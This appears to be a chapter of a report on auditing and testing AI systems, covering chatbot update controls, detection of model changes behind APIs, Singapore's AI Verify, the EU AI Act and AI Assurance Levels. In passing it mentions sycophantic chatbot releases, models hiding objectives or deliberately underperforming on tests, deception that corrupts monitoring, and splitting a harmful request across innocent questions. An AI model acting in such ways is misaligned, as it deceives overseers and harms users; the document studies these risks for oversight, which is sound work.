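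A test before release would not have stopped the May edit, because a person who can skip the review can usually skip the tests too. An auditor could have found the weakness after February by asking an engineer to try to change the prompt of a test copy without approval. If the change went through, the control did not work, whatever the written policy required. Once the edit was live, automated tests could have limited the damage. A program that sent the bot a few ordinary questions every ten minutes might have detected the problem quickly, because the bot was bringing up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

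In July 2025, after xAI had begun publishing its prompts on GitHub, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Readers could see a recently added line telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, but they could not have predicted the posts from it. xAI later blamed an update to other code that fed the bot instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update had been live for 16 hours.

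The July incident shows two limits of a published prompt as evidence. The file may not contain everything the model receives, and even complete instructions do not determine how a particular model will act on them. An auditor can check for omissions by comparing the file with the instructions recorded in the bot's logs, but finding out how the model acts on those instructions requires a test. If xAI's staff had reviewed and approved the July update, an audit of approvals would have found nothing wrong, but testing the updated bot on extremist posts might have revealed the problem.

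### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of physical products often require a new application for each significant change, which would be slow for software retrained every few months. A US law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve certain future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not binding, sets out the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

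In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it later to reduce false alarms.

1. The manufacturer describes each change it plans to make, in this case retraining on more data to reduce false alarms. It also states how often it expects to update the software, whether the updates install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
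2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and release, with the pass marks fixed in advance. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The protocol also covers what the manufacturer will tell users, how it will monitor the new version, and whether it can restore the old one.
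3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, such as the risk of missing more emergencies, and explains how the tests address them.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the protocol and keeps records. If the retrained software passes its tests but can now also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer makes a listed change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the protocol's. It also needs a new application. Departing from a plan generally makes a device legally adulterated, as poor manufacturing practice does for a drug.

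Comparing each version with the original device prevents small losses from adding up across updates. If the original detects 95% of emergencies and each update is allowed to detect two percentage points fewer than the previous version, five updates could lower the rate to 85%. When every update is compared with the original instead, the lowest acceptable rate stays at 93%, apart from sampling error in the tests.

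*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original when tested on data from patients who were not in the training data. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

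Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 had one. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that a later study covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most AI device manufacturers did not use them.

The plans suit products with a narrow purpose. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. A chatbot maker could write such a plan for retraining its nerve-agent filter and set a maximum rate of missed requests. A plan for making the chatbot's personality more engaging would be much harder to write. A plan also covers only the risks someone has thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a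 plan it wrote that month might well have left sycophancy out.

### Certifying a carmaker's update process

UN Regulation No. 156 leaves more decisions to the manufacturer. It took effect in January 2021 and covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles whose software can be updated, whether in a workshop or over the air. In the EU, new types of car have had to comply since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply it.

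An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years, and it can check the system again at any time. The manufacturer needs this certificate before the authority will approve a vehicle type under the regulation.

For each update, the manufacturer must record the old and new versions, identify the vehicles that will receive it and confirm that it is compatible with them. It then decides whether the update affects anything the authority has approved, such as the steering. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval before releasing the update. The vehicle itself must protect updates against tampering and, if an over-the-air update fails, return to the previous version or to a safe state.

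The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation No. 79, so steering software has the identifier R79SWIN. An inspector can read it through a standard connection and look up which software versions it covers. Manufacturers that do not store the identifier in the vehicle must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

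The manufacturer must change the identifier when a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. If the manufacturer decides that an update does not affect the approval, the identifier can stay the same. Two cars with the same identifier may therefore run different software, and the inspector relies on the manufacturer's judgement that the difference does not matter. An auditor should sample the updates that the manufacturer classified as having no effect, because a wrong classification could not be detected from the identifier.

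A chatbot company could avoid this weakness by giving each model, prompt, filter and set of routing rules a fingerprint like those used to check training files. The fingerprint of Grok's prompt would have changed on 14 May whether or not anyone thought the edit was important. A fingerprint missing from the approved list could have set off an alarm, provided whoever made the edit could not also change the list.

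### Detecting a change from outside

Most users cannot see a company's fingerprints, but they can test whether the model behind a service has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a method for companies that run published models for others. The tester sends the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the service and to a copy of the published model. Answers vary even when the model is the same, so the test measures whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from one source do:

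$$D = S_{\text{service}} + S_{\text{copy}} - 2S_{\text{between}}$$

Each $S$ is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by how often they have the same token in the same position. For identical models, $D$ should be close to zero. To check whether $D$ is larger than chance would explain, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and count how often the shuffled groups give a $D$ at least as large.

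In simulations, the test typically detected compressed or otherwise altered models about 77% of the time. It also detected extra training on computer code, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles, so a tester does not always need to guess which subject a change concerns. In the summer of 2024, checks costing less than a dollar each showed that 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models served versions that differed from those Meta had released.

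Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the letter "x" and record the probabilities it returns for the first token of the answer. These vary slightly, so the method compares averages. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of extra training, and hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

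The researchers monitored 189 services for a combined 43 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms, so they counted only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

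In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for probabilities by finding prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the service may answer "Yes" about half the time and "The" the other half. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it gives the same word every time. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public list of changes directly confirmed one of these, in which Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different one.

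A dishonest company could also switch models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write, after allowing for honest differences in settings. In its tests, another model answered 10% of 200 requests. The method detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and raised false alarms on honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the switch. The method requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot use it to check closed models.

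None of these methods shows whether a detected change made the model more dangerous, or whether anyone approved it. A jump in the probabilities could come from new safety training, a different system prompt or new graphics chips. In one case, Chauvin and colleagues think the service had changed only how it converted tokens into text. A steady signal doesn't prove that the service matches the tested version, because the two may already have differed when monitoring began. A company might also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep its answers to them constant, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this as one way a company could evade detection.

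The tester also has to monitor the right product. Software companies that use xAI's models can write their own system prompts, so steady test results from the service those companies use would not rule out an edit to the prompt of the bot on X.

Still, detecting a change can be valuable because companies sometimes don't know their product has changed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found the cause. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. An auditor reading release approvals could have missed these faults, since nobody had intended to change how the model answered. Regular tests of the answers users were getting would have had a better chance of finding them.

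### Making every update trigger a test

Since even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful change, a company's update procedure is useful evidence about behaviour only if it makes staff run tests and stop the release when the results are bad. The chatbot maker might adopt rules like these:

| What changes | What staff run before release |
|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | Tests of refusals and sycophancy, plus ordinary questions |
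| The model | All tests |
| A filter | Tests of refusals, plus harmless requests that it might block |
| Routing | All tests, sent by the route that users' questions will take |
| Chips or the software that runs the model | A comparison with the old answers, then all tests if they differ |

A company that tests often needs to choose its pass mark carefully. Suppose the maker ships forty updates a year and requires 300 refusals in 300 trials each time. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about a quarter of the updates, or ten a year, will fail by bad luck, as in the test of 4,000 combinations. Staff will then be tempted to rerun the test until the update passes. The maker could instead use 1,000 trials and allow up to four failures. An update with a failure rate of 1% would then pass less than 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would fail less than 1% of the time. This takes 40,000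 trials a year, which is practical if a program can judge most of the answers.

The auditor can then check a sample of releases to confirm that each has a test result from before the release, and that the fingerprints in the result match what users received. The auditor should also search the live system's logs for changes that bypassed the release process, as the Grok edit may have. Staff may classify a large change as small to avoid the longer tests, so the auditor should run the full set of tests on a few changes that staff called minor.

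Emergencies need a separate rule. OpenAI's edit to the system prompt on that Sunday night was also an update, and waiting several days for a full set of tests would have left users with the sycophantic model in the meantime. The procedure could let two senior engineers approve such an edit after a short test, provided the full tests follow within a day. The auditor would check that the full tests took place and count how often the company declared an emergency.

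## AI Verify, the EU AI Act and AI Assurance Levels: how current schemes divide the claims

Several schemes specify which claims AI developers should test, which they should document and who should check the results. Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary checklist for companies that build or use AI. The EU AI Act is binding law, with one set of rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and another for general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

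| Scheme | Main subjects of tests | Main subjects of documents | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Harmful output, robustness, fairness, causes of predictions | Data, security, staff responsibilities, information for users | The company, or an auditor it chooses |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Design, data, risk management, quality system | Usually the company itself |
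| EU rules for the most capable models | Dangerous abilities, strength of safeguards | Risk framework, a report on each model, incidents | The company, usually with outside testers, and the European Commission |
| AI Assurance Levels | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, whether users get the audited model | Decisions, training logs, use of computing power | An independent auditor |

### Singapore's AI Verify

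*AI Verify Testing Framework* (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025) is the current checklist from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a foundation set up to develop the scheme. It divides 11 principles into 112 items, each with a step and the evidence that would show the company had taken it. The company answers yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation. Only five items call for what the framework labels technical testing.

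| Principle | Items | Technical tests | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 0 | Tell people that a product uses AI |
| Explainability | 2 | 1 | Measure how much each input contributed to a prediction |
| Reproducibility | 12 | 0 | Record the code, settings and data behind each version |
| Safety | 17 | 1 | Try to provoke harmful output |
| Security | 14 | 0 | Plan the response to an attack |
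| Robustness | 10 | 1 | Add typos and synonyms to prompts and compare the scores |
| Fairness | 11 | 2 | Compare error rates between groups of people |
| Data governance | 6 | 0 | Keep a record of where data came from |
| Accountability | 16 | 0 | Set up a committee to oversee AI |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 0 | Define when a person reviews a decision |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 2 | 0 | Assess energy and water use |

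The table understates the role of testing, because about twenty other items require documents that record a test. Under reproducibility, for example, the company runs the same input several times, checks that the outputs stay within limits it has chosen, and keeps the results. An auditor who reads only the record has to trust the company's account of its own test.

The six items on data governance cover these subjects:

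- the quality of the data, including whether it contains dangerous or copyrighted material
- a provenance record, with the sources, the people who labelled the data and any later changes
- compliance with data protection and copyright law
- detection of personal information in the system's output
- staff training
- other people's rights in the data, and how the company responds to complaints

The provenance item also covers how the company manages the risk when it cannot easily establish where data came from. But none of the six calls for a search of the stored training data for sources missing from the record. A developer with a neat but incomplete record could answer yes to the provenance item, so the answer would not help the novelist who suspects that the developer used her book.

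*AI Verify Primer* (AI Verify Foundation, 2023) states that AI Verify does not set a pass mark either. In the 2025 version, the company's own staff decide whether a safety score is acceptable. A chatbot maker could therefore complete the safety test with 50 easy prompts and a refusal rate of 90%. A customer who wants evidence for the 99% claim needs to see the prompts and the score as well as the completed checklist.

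Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless think AI Verify matches claims to evidence best among the schemes they reviewed, because many of its claims are narrow enough for tests to support. AI Verify does not show whether a model deceives people or has a hidden objective.

AI Verify began in 2022 with older kinds of AI, such as programs that sort loan applications, and in 2023 its software could not test generative models. The AI Verify Foundation has since released Project Moonshot, an open-source tool for testing language models, and the 2025 framework covers both older and generative AI. In a 2025 trial described by PR Newswire, 16 testing firms worked with 17 organisations that used generative AI in ten industries. They found that risks often depended on industry, language and culture, which made it hard to choose tests, and they recommended involving subject experts throughout.

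In October 2026 Singapore added a guide to testing AI agents and a scheme for accrediting testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026), the guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it opens and the decisions it makes. This coverage is useful because an agent can deliver a correct report after reading files it had no permission to open.

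Accreditation is a kind of process audit of the testers. Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors examine a firm's technical competence, finances and capacity, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The programme warns customers that an accredited firm's results do not guarantee safety or cover later changes to the product.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

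The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk based on its use. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, and so are many systems that grade students or judge creditworthiness. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it.

For most uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself under Annex VI. Annex VII involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose either route if they fully apply recognised EU standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use Annex VII. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves a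 notified body.

| | Self-assessment (Annex VI) | Outside assessment (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | The provider verifies it | The notified body approves it and audits it periodically |
| Technical file | The provider examines it | The notified body examines it and can see the training and test data where necessary |
| Tests | The provider runs them | The notified body can demand more, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
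| The trained model | The provider has it | The notified body can get access, including to the weights, if other ways of checking are not enough |
| Later changes | The provider decides whether they need a new assessment | The notified body must approve those that could affect compliance |

Both routes use the same technical file, which has to include:

- the system's purpose, versions and instructions for use
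- the main design choices and the computing power used
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- test methods and results, with dated and signed reports
- the arrangements for human oversight, cybersecurity and risk management
- changes over the system's life and a plan for monitoring it after sale

The quality system consists of written procedures on 13 subjects, including design, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

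A provider of hiring software therefore has to produce both test results and process records, much as the developer of flight software does. Aviation authorities review the developer's records before approving an aircraft, but under Annex VI no outsider has to look at the provider's file before the software goes on sale. National authorities can ask for the file afterwards. They can also get access to the training data and, in limited circumstances, the source code.

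Some requirements don't make clear what counts as evidence. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no threshold for this and no way to check it. A provider of hiring software could give recruiters some deliberately wrong rankings and count how many they noticed, or it could just file a training manual, which would be much weaker evidence.

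A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The provider of a system that keeps learning can describe certain changes in advance, as in the FDA's change control plans, and those changes do not count as substantial.

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cooley, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. A provider that lawfully sold a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new obligations, unless its design changes significantly. An auditor might therefore have to establish when the first copy was sold.

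The same amending law introduced a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, that requires both kinds of evidence to check. Providers may not sell AI systems that are intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack adequate safeguards. A tester can check whether ordinary prompts produce the images. The rule also covers whether the provider corrects reported misuse, which an auditor has to check in the provider's complaint records.

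### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. All developers must document their models, although some open-source models are exempt from part of this requirement. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

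The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that do not sign it have to show compliance in some other way.

For models with systemic risk, the Code asks for tests for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over AI. Testers have to try to draw out the model's full abilities and allow for the possibility that it is deliberately underperforming. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. If the search fails, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

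The developer also has to document its work:

- a framework that sets out which risks it will accept and who decides
- a report on each model, with the test results and the reasons for releasing it
- its security measures
- serious incidents and its response to them

The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for more. Five samples give almost no information about a failure rate, since a model that fails one time in ten would produce five samples with no failures 59% of the time. But a reader can use them to check whether the questions were sensible and the graders judged the answers fairly.

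The Code relies less on outsiders to check the company's procedures. It calls for an internal audit function or an equivalent, with external assurance "as appropriate". An outside evaluator might therefore test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, while nobody independent checks whether managers followed the framework when they released the model.

Every developer that signs the Code's transparency chapter also keeps a file on each model's design, training and energy use. The Act separately requires the public summary of training content.

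The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand a developer's documents, including the results of safety tests. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The evaluators can ask for access through an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model) or by other means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

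The AI Office is now also responsible for most products whose maker built the underlying model, though Cooley notes exceptions, including law enforcement and finance. One authority can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model behind it, which makes it less likely that two authorities each assume the other has checked the filters.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

An auditor can assess part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

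Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible system and overlooking riskier ones. For example, a chatbot maker's public product may refuse requests for nerve-agent instructions while its researchers use a version without filters.

Configuration drift means that the system in use no longer matches the audited one, perhaps because someone edited the system prompt, as happened at xAI.

Non-compositional safety means that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe together. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but give the user the recipe through its answers to five innocent-looking questions in separate conversations. An auditor can also overestimate the risk by focusing on a model's dangerous abilities and overlooking the filters and monitoring that keep users from exploiting them.

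Boundary mismatch means checking security in the wrong place. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

AI Verify and the EU's high-risk rules mostly deal with one system at a time, so they are especially prone to portfolio blindness. The AI Assurance Levels are meant to cover the whole company, although the lowest level does so only to a small extent.

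### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each level adds to the access and methods of the one below. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Methods | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; staff ignoring written procedures; deliberate concealment |
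| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some internals of important systems; samples of logs and training data; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; tracing decisions; checking that users get the audited model | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Weights of all models; all relevant staff; detailed records of computing power | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them; study of model internals | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
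| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company; facilities and staff at short notice | Several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections; dismantling sample chips | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

For each level, the paper gives an example of what an auditor could conclude:

- **AAL-1:** three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.
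- **AAL-2:** the auditor repeated the company's tests of the model's abilities, and the company followed its approval procedure for this release.
- **AAL-3:** the auditor can see all major training runs, and the records of computing power rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size.
- **AAL-4:** hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company obeyed agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them.

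These examples move from the model's behaviour towards the company's conduct. The higher levels mainly protect against a company that deceives its auditor. They protect less against a model that deceives its developer, because honest staff with complete records may not know about a hidden objective. AAL-3 auditors would study the model's internals, but Brundage and colleagues still list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques (methods for giving a model the intended aims) among the remaining uncertainties.

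AAL-3 relies heavily on compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide about 73 million chip-hours in a month. If its records account for only 90% of that, 7.3 million chip-hours are missing. Meta reported using about 7 million to train Llama 3.1 70B, so the gap could hide the training of a similar model. Auditors can use compute accounting to look for models missing from the company's list, much as financial auditors check later payments for unrecorded debts. It is less useful for finding small training runs, which can still make a model more dangerous.

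Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for models no more than a year behind the best, and they want the leading companies to move to AAL-2 soon. Auditors had already piloted AAL-1 when the paper was written in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They suggest that governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

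### How often to audit

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company according to how fast that part changes, because audit results go out of date when the company changes its product.

| What changes | Examples | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Safety culture, release rules, plans for handling incidents | Once or twice a year |
| Individual decisions | Training runs, releases, responses to incidents | After each event |
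| The live service | Answers, configuration, how people use it | Continuously, by automated monitoring |

They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and route to users. A significant change would automatically suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed it. This rule is hard to apply because nobody has agreed how much a model's abilities must change to count as significant. A low threshold would suspend certificates constantly, while a high one could miss gradual changes.

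The EU's Code makes a similar distinction but relies on the developer. Developers have to update a model report when they learn of a change that undermines its conclusions, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

### California, insurers and the industry's own position

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But they do not have to hire an outside evaluator or auditor. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required independent audits.

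Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped its means of verifying them. That is largely fair, but the law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect employees who report dangers, and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who knows that a published statement is false may be better placed to expose it than an auditor who visits for three weeks.

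AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, created by a company that also arranges insurance for them. It combines a yearly audit of a company's safeguards with technical tests at least every three months. An insurer loses money if an agent it covers causes damage, so unlike the plants' auditors in Gujarat, it has a reason to want accurate results. But it also wants to sell policies, and it might not care about harms that its policies exclude. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the company that created AIUC-1.

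The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment but wants developers to decide when it is useful. Its report on the subject describes three roles for assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, examine the model with methods of their own, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The forum says outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it.

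The report acknowledges that documents may not reflect how a safeguard performs under attack, and that reviewing a test's design will not reveal errors in how staff ran it, though repeating the test might. It disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about who decides what to examine. They want auditors to choose their own methods and widen their enquiries when they find something unexpected, because a company that sets a narrow scope can technically meet its commitments while leaving its largest risks unexamined.

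### The case for lighter assessment

Cost is a stronger argument for small companies than for large ones. A developer that released four major models a year would pay between $1.2 million and $2.4 million to have all four audited at AAL-1, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. A start-up with twenty employees that sells hiring software might go out of business if it had to pay that much, and a mistake in its software would probably do less damage than one in a model used by millions. The EU allows smaller companies simpler documentation, and Singapore charges testing firms nothing for accreditation.

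Confidentiality is a serious concern for the leading developers too. An auditor with a copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and one who works for several developers could pass secrets from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a developer's test exactly may require information or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share.

Other industries reduce this risk by having auditors work at the company's offices on monitored computers, or by splitting the work so that nobody sees everything. Secure computing environments can also hide the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but Brundage and colleagues report that such trials have so far used only small systems not in commercial use.

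The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Many of the people who understand advanced models own shares in the companies that build them. Financial audit rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. To stay below 15%, an auditor with equally large clients needs at least seven, which is difficult with so few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need to take on other kinds of client.

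Recital 125 of the AI Act makes a similar argument for self-assessment. It limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", partly because existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. But self-assessment gives companies less reason to hire outside assessors, and with few customers the profession will grow slowly.

Seth and Sankarapu worry that light assessment will become permanent. Companies want to release products quickly, governments want their own industries to succeed, and tests of behaviour are easier to run than studies of a model's internals. Once a law accepts the easier evidence, they argue, later laws are likely to copy it, though they present this as plausible rather than as an established trend. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules only partly fits this expectation, because the same law strengthened the AI Office and left the office's new enforcement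 powers on schedule.

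## Criteria for assigning a claim to a test, an audit or both

AI Verify, the EU AI Act and the AI Assurance Levels list subjects to test and subjects to document. An assessor may still have to choose a method for a claim that is on none of these lists. The cases from flight software to chatbot updates show what the choice depends on.

| Claim | Why testing fell short | What an audit can add | Where the audit failed or could fail |
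|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | Showing this takes billions of hours | Review of requirements, code and tests | Boeing employees did not tell the FAA about a bad simulator result |
| Every vial in a batch is sterile | Testing destroys vials, and small samples miss rare contamination | Evidence that the batch stayed within proven limits | Ranbaxy falsified its records |
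| A company's accounts are correct and complete | A missing entry leaves nothing to check | Tests of the controls over recording | EY reportedly did not ask a bank whether Wirecard's cash existed |
| A driverless car obeys local traffic rules | There are too many places and situations | Review of how the maker follows and applies local law | A correct list of rules would not have revealed Waymo's trouble with school buses |
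| A developer had permission to use its training data | Permission leaves no mark on a model | Licences, invoices and download logs | Regulators do not routinely compare published summaries with the data |
| A diesel car meets emission limits on the road | The software recognised the laboratory test | A description of the emission controls, which tells testers where to look | Volkswagen left the software out of its applications |
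| A model has no hidden objective | A model that conceals its objective can pass | Training data and records of what training rewarded | Staff may not know about the objective themselves |
| Every chatbot update is safe to release | Results apply only to the version tested | Evidence that staff test and approve each update | OpenAI ran its usual checks, which had no test for sycophancy |

Several of these audits failed because the assessor depended on information that the company controlled. Better information often came from outside the company. A university measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road, a school district's cameras filmed Waymo's cars, and engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. Two theories, one from economics and one from the study of regulation, help explain when buyers and regulators need more information than they can get from the product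 itself.

### Credence goods

Buyers can judge the colour of a shirt before they pay for it and the taste of a meal once they eat it. Economists call the shirt a search good and the meal an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use.

Car repair is a standard example. If a garage replaces an engine that needed only a small adjustment, the car runs again and the owner cannot tell that the new engine was unnecessary. Competition does not prevent this fraud. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model two rival garages and prove that the market has no equilibrium without fraud. They also cite a finding that the general population in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. Doctors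 may be healthier than other people, but they are also harder to talk into unnecessary operations.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) discusses two partial remedies. If a garage gets paid only when the car works, it has to do enough work, but it can still charge for a part it never fitted. If the owner asks to keep the old part, the garage can't make that false charge, but it can still replace a part that had no fault. An owner who knows about cars might notice this by looking at the old part.

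A contract that makes a chatbot's maker pay for harmful answers gives the maker a reason to prevent them, but it doesn't show the customer whether the maker licensed its training data. For that, the customer needs evidence such as the licences themselves.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to AI. The paper counts bias as a credence attribute because it appears only over many observations. A single user sees too few answers to notice it, but an assessor with thousands of prompts can measure it. Potemkin attributes are those that outsiders cannot discover without inside information, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system. Roughly, credence attributes need large tests and Potemkin attributes need audits.

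This theory assumes that the seller knows more than the buyer, as a mechanic knows whether the engine needed replacing. But an AI developer may not know that its model has a hidden objective.

### When to regulate management instead of results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, ask a similar question on behalf of governments. A regulator that wants safer meat can order plants to use a particular method, set a limit on salmonella in the product, or require each plant to plan how it will control the hazards. They call the last of these management-based regulation. The best choice depends on how much it costs to measure results and how similar the firms are:

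| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Set a limit on results or prescribe a method | Set a limit on results |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescribe a method | Regulate management |

Food plants belong in the bottom right. Laboratories can test only a few samples, and fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also work differently from one another, so a single prescribed method would suit few of them. Since the late 1990s, US rules have therefore required meat and fish plants to list the hazards at each step, choose the points where staff can control them, set a limit for each point and record whether they kept to it. The Department of Agriculture still tests meat for salmonella.

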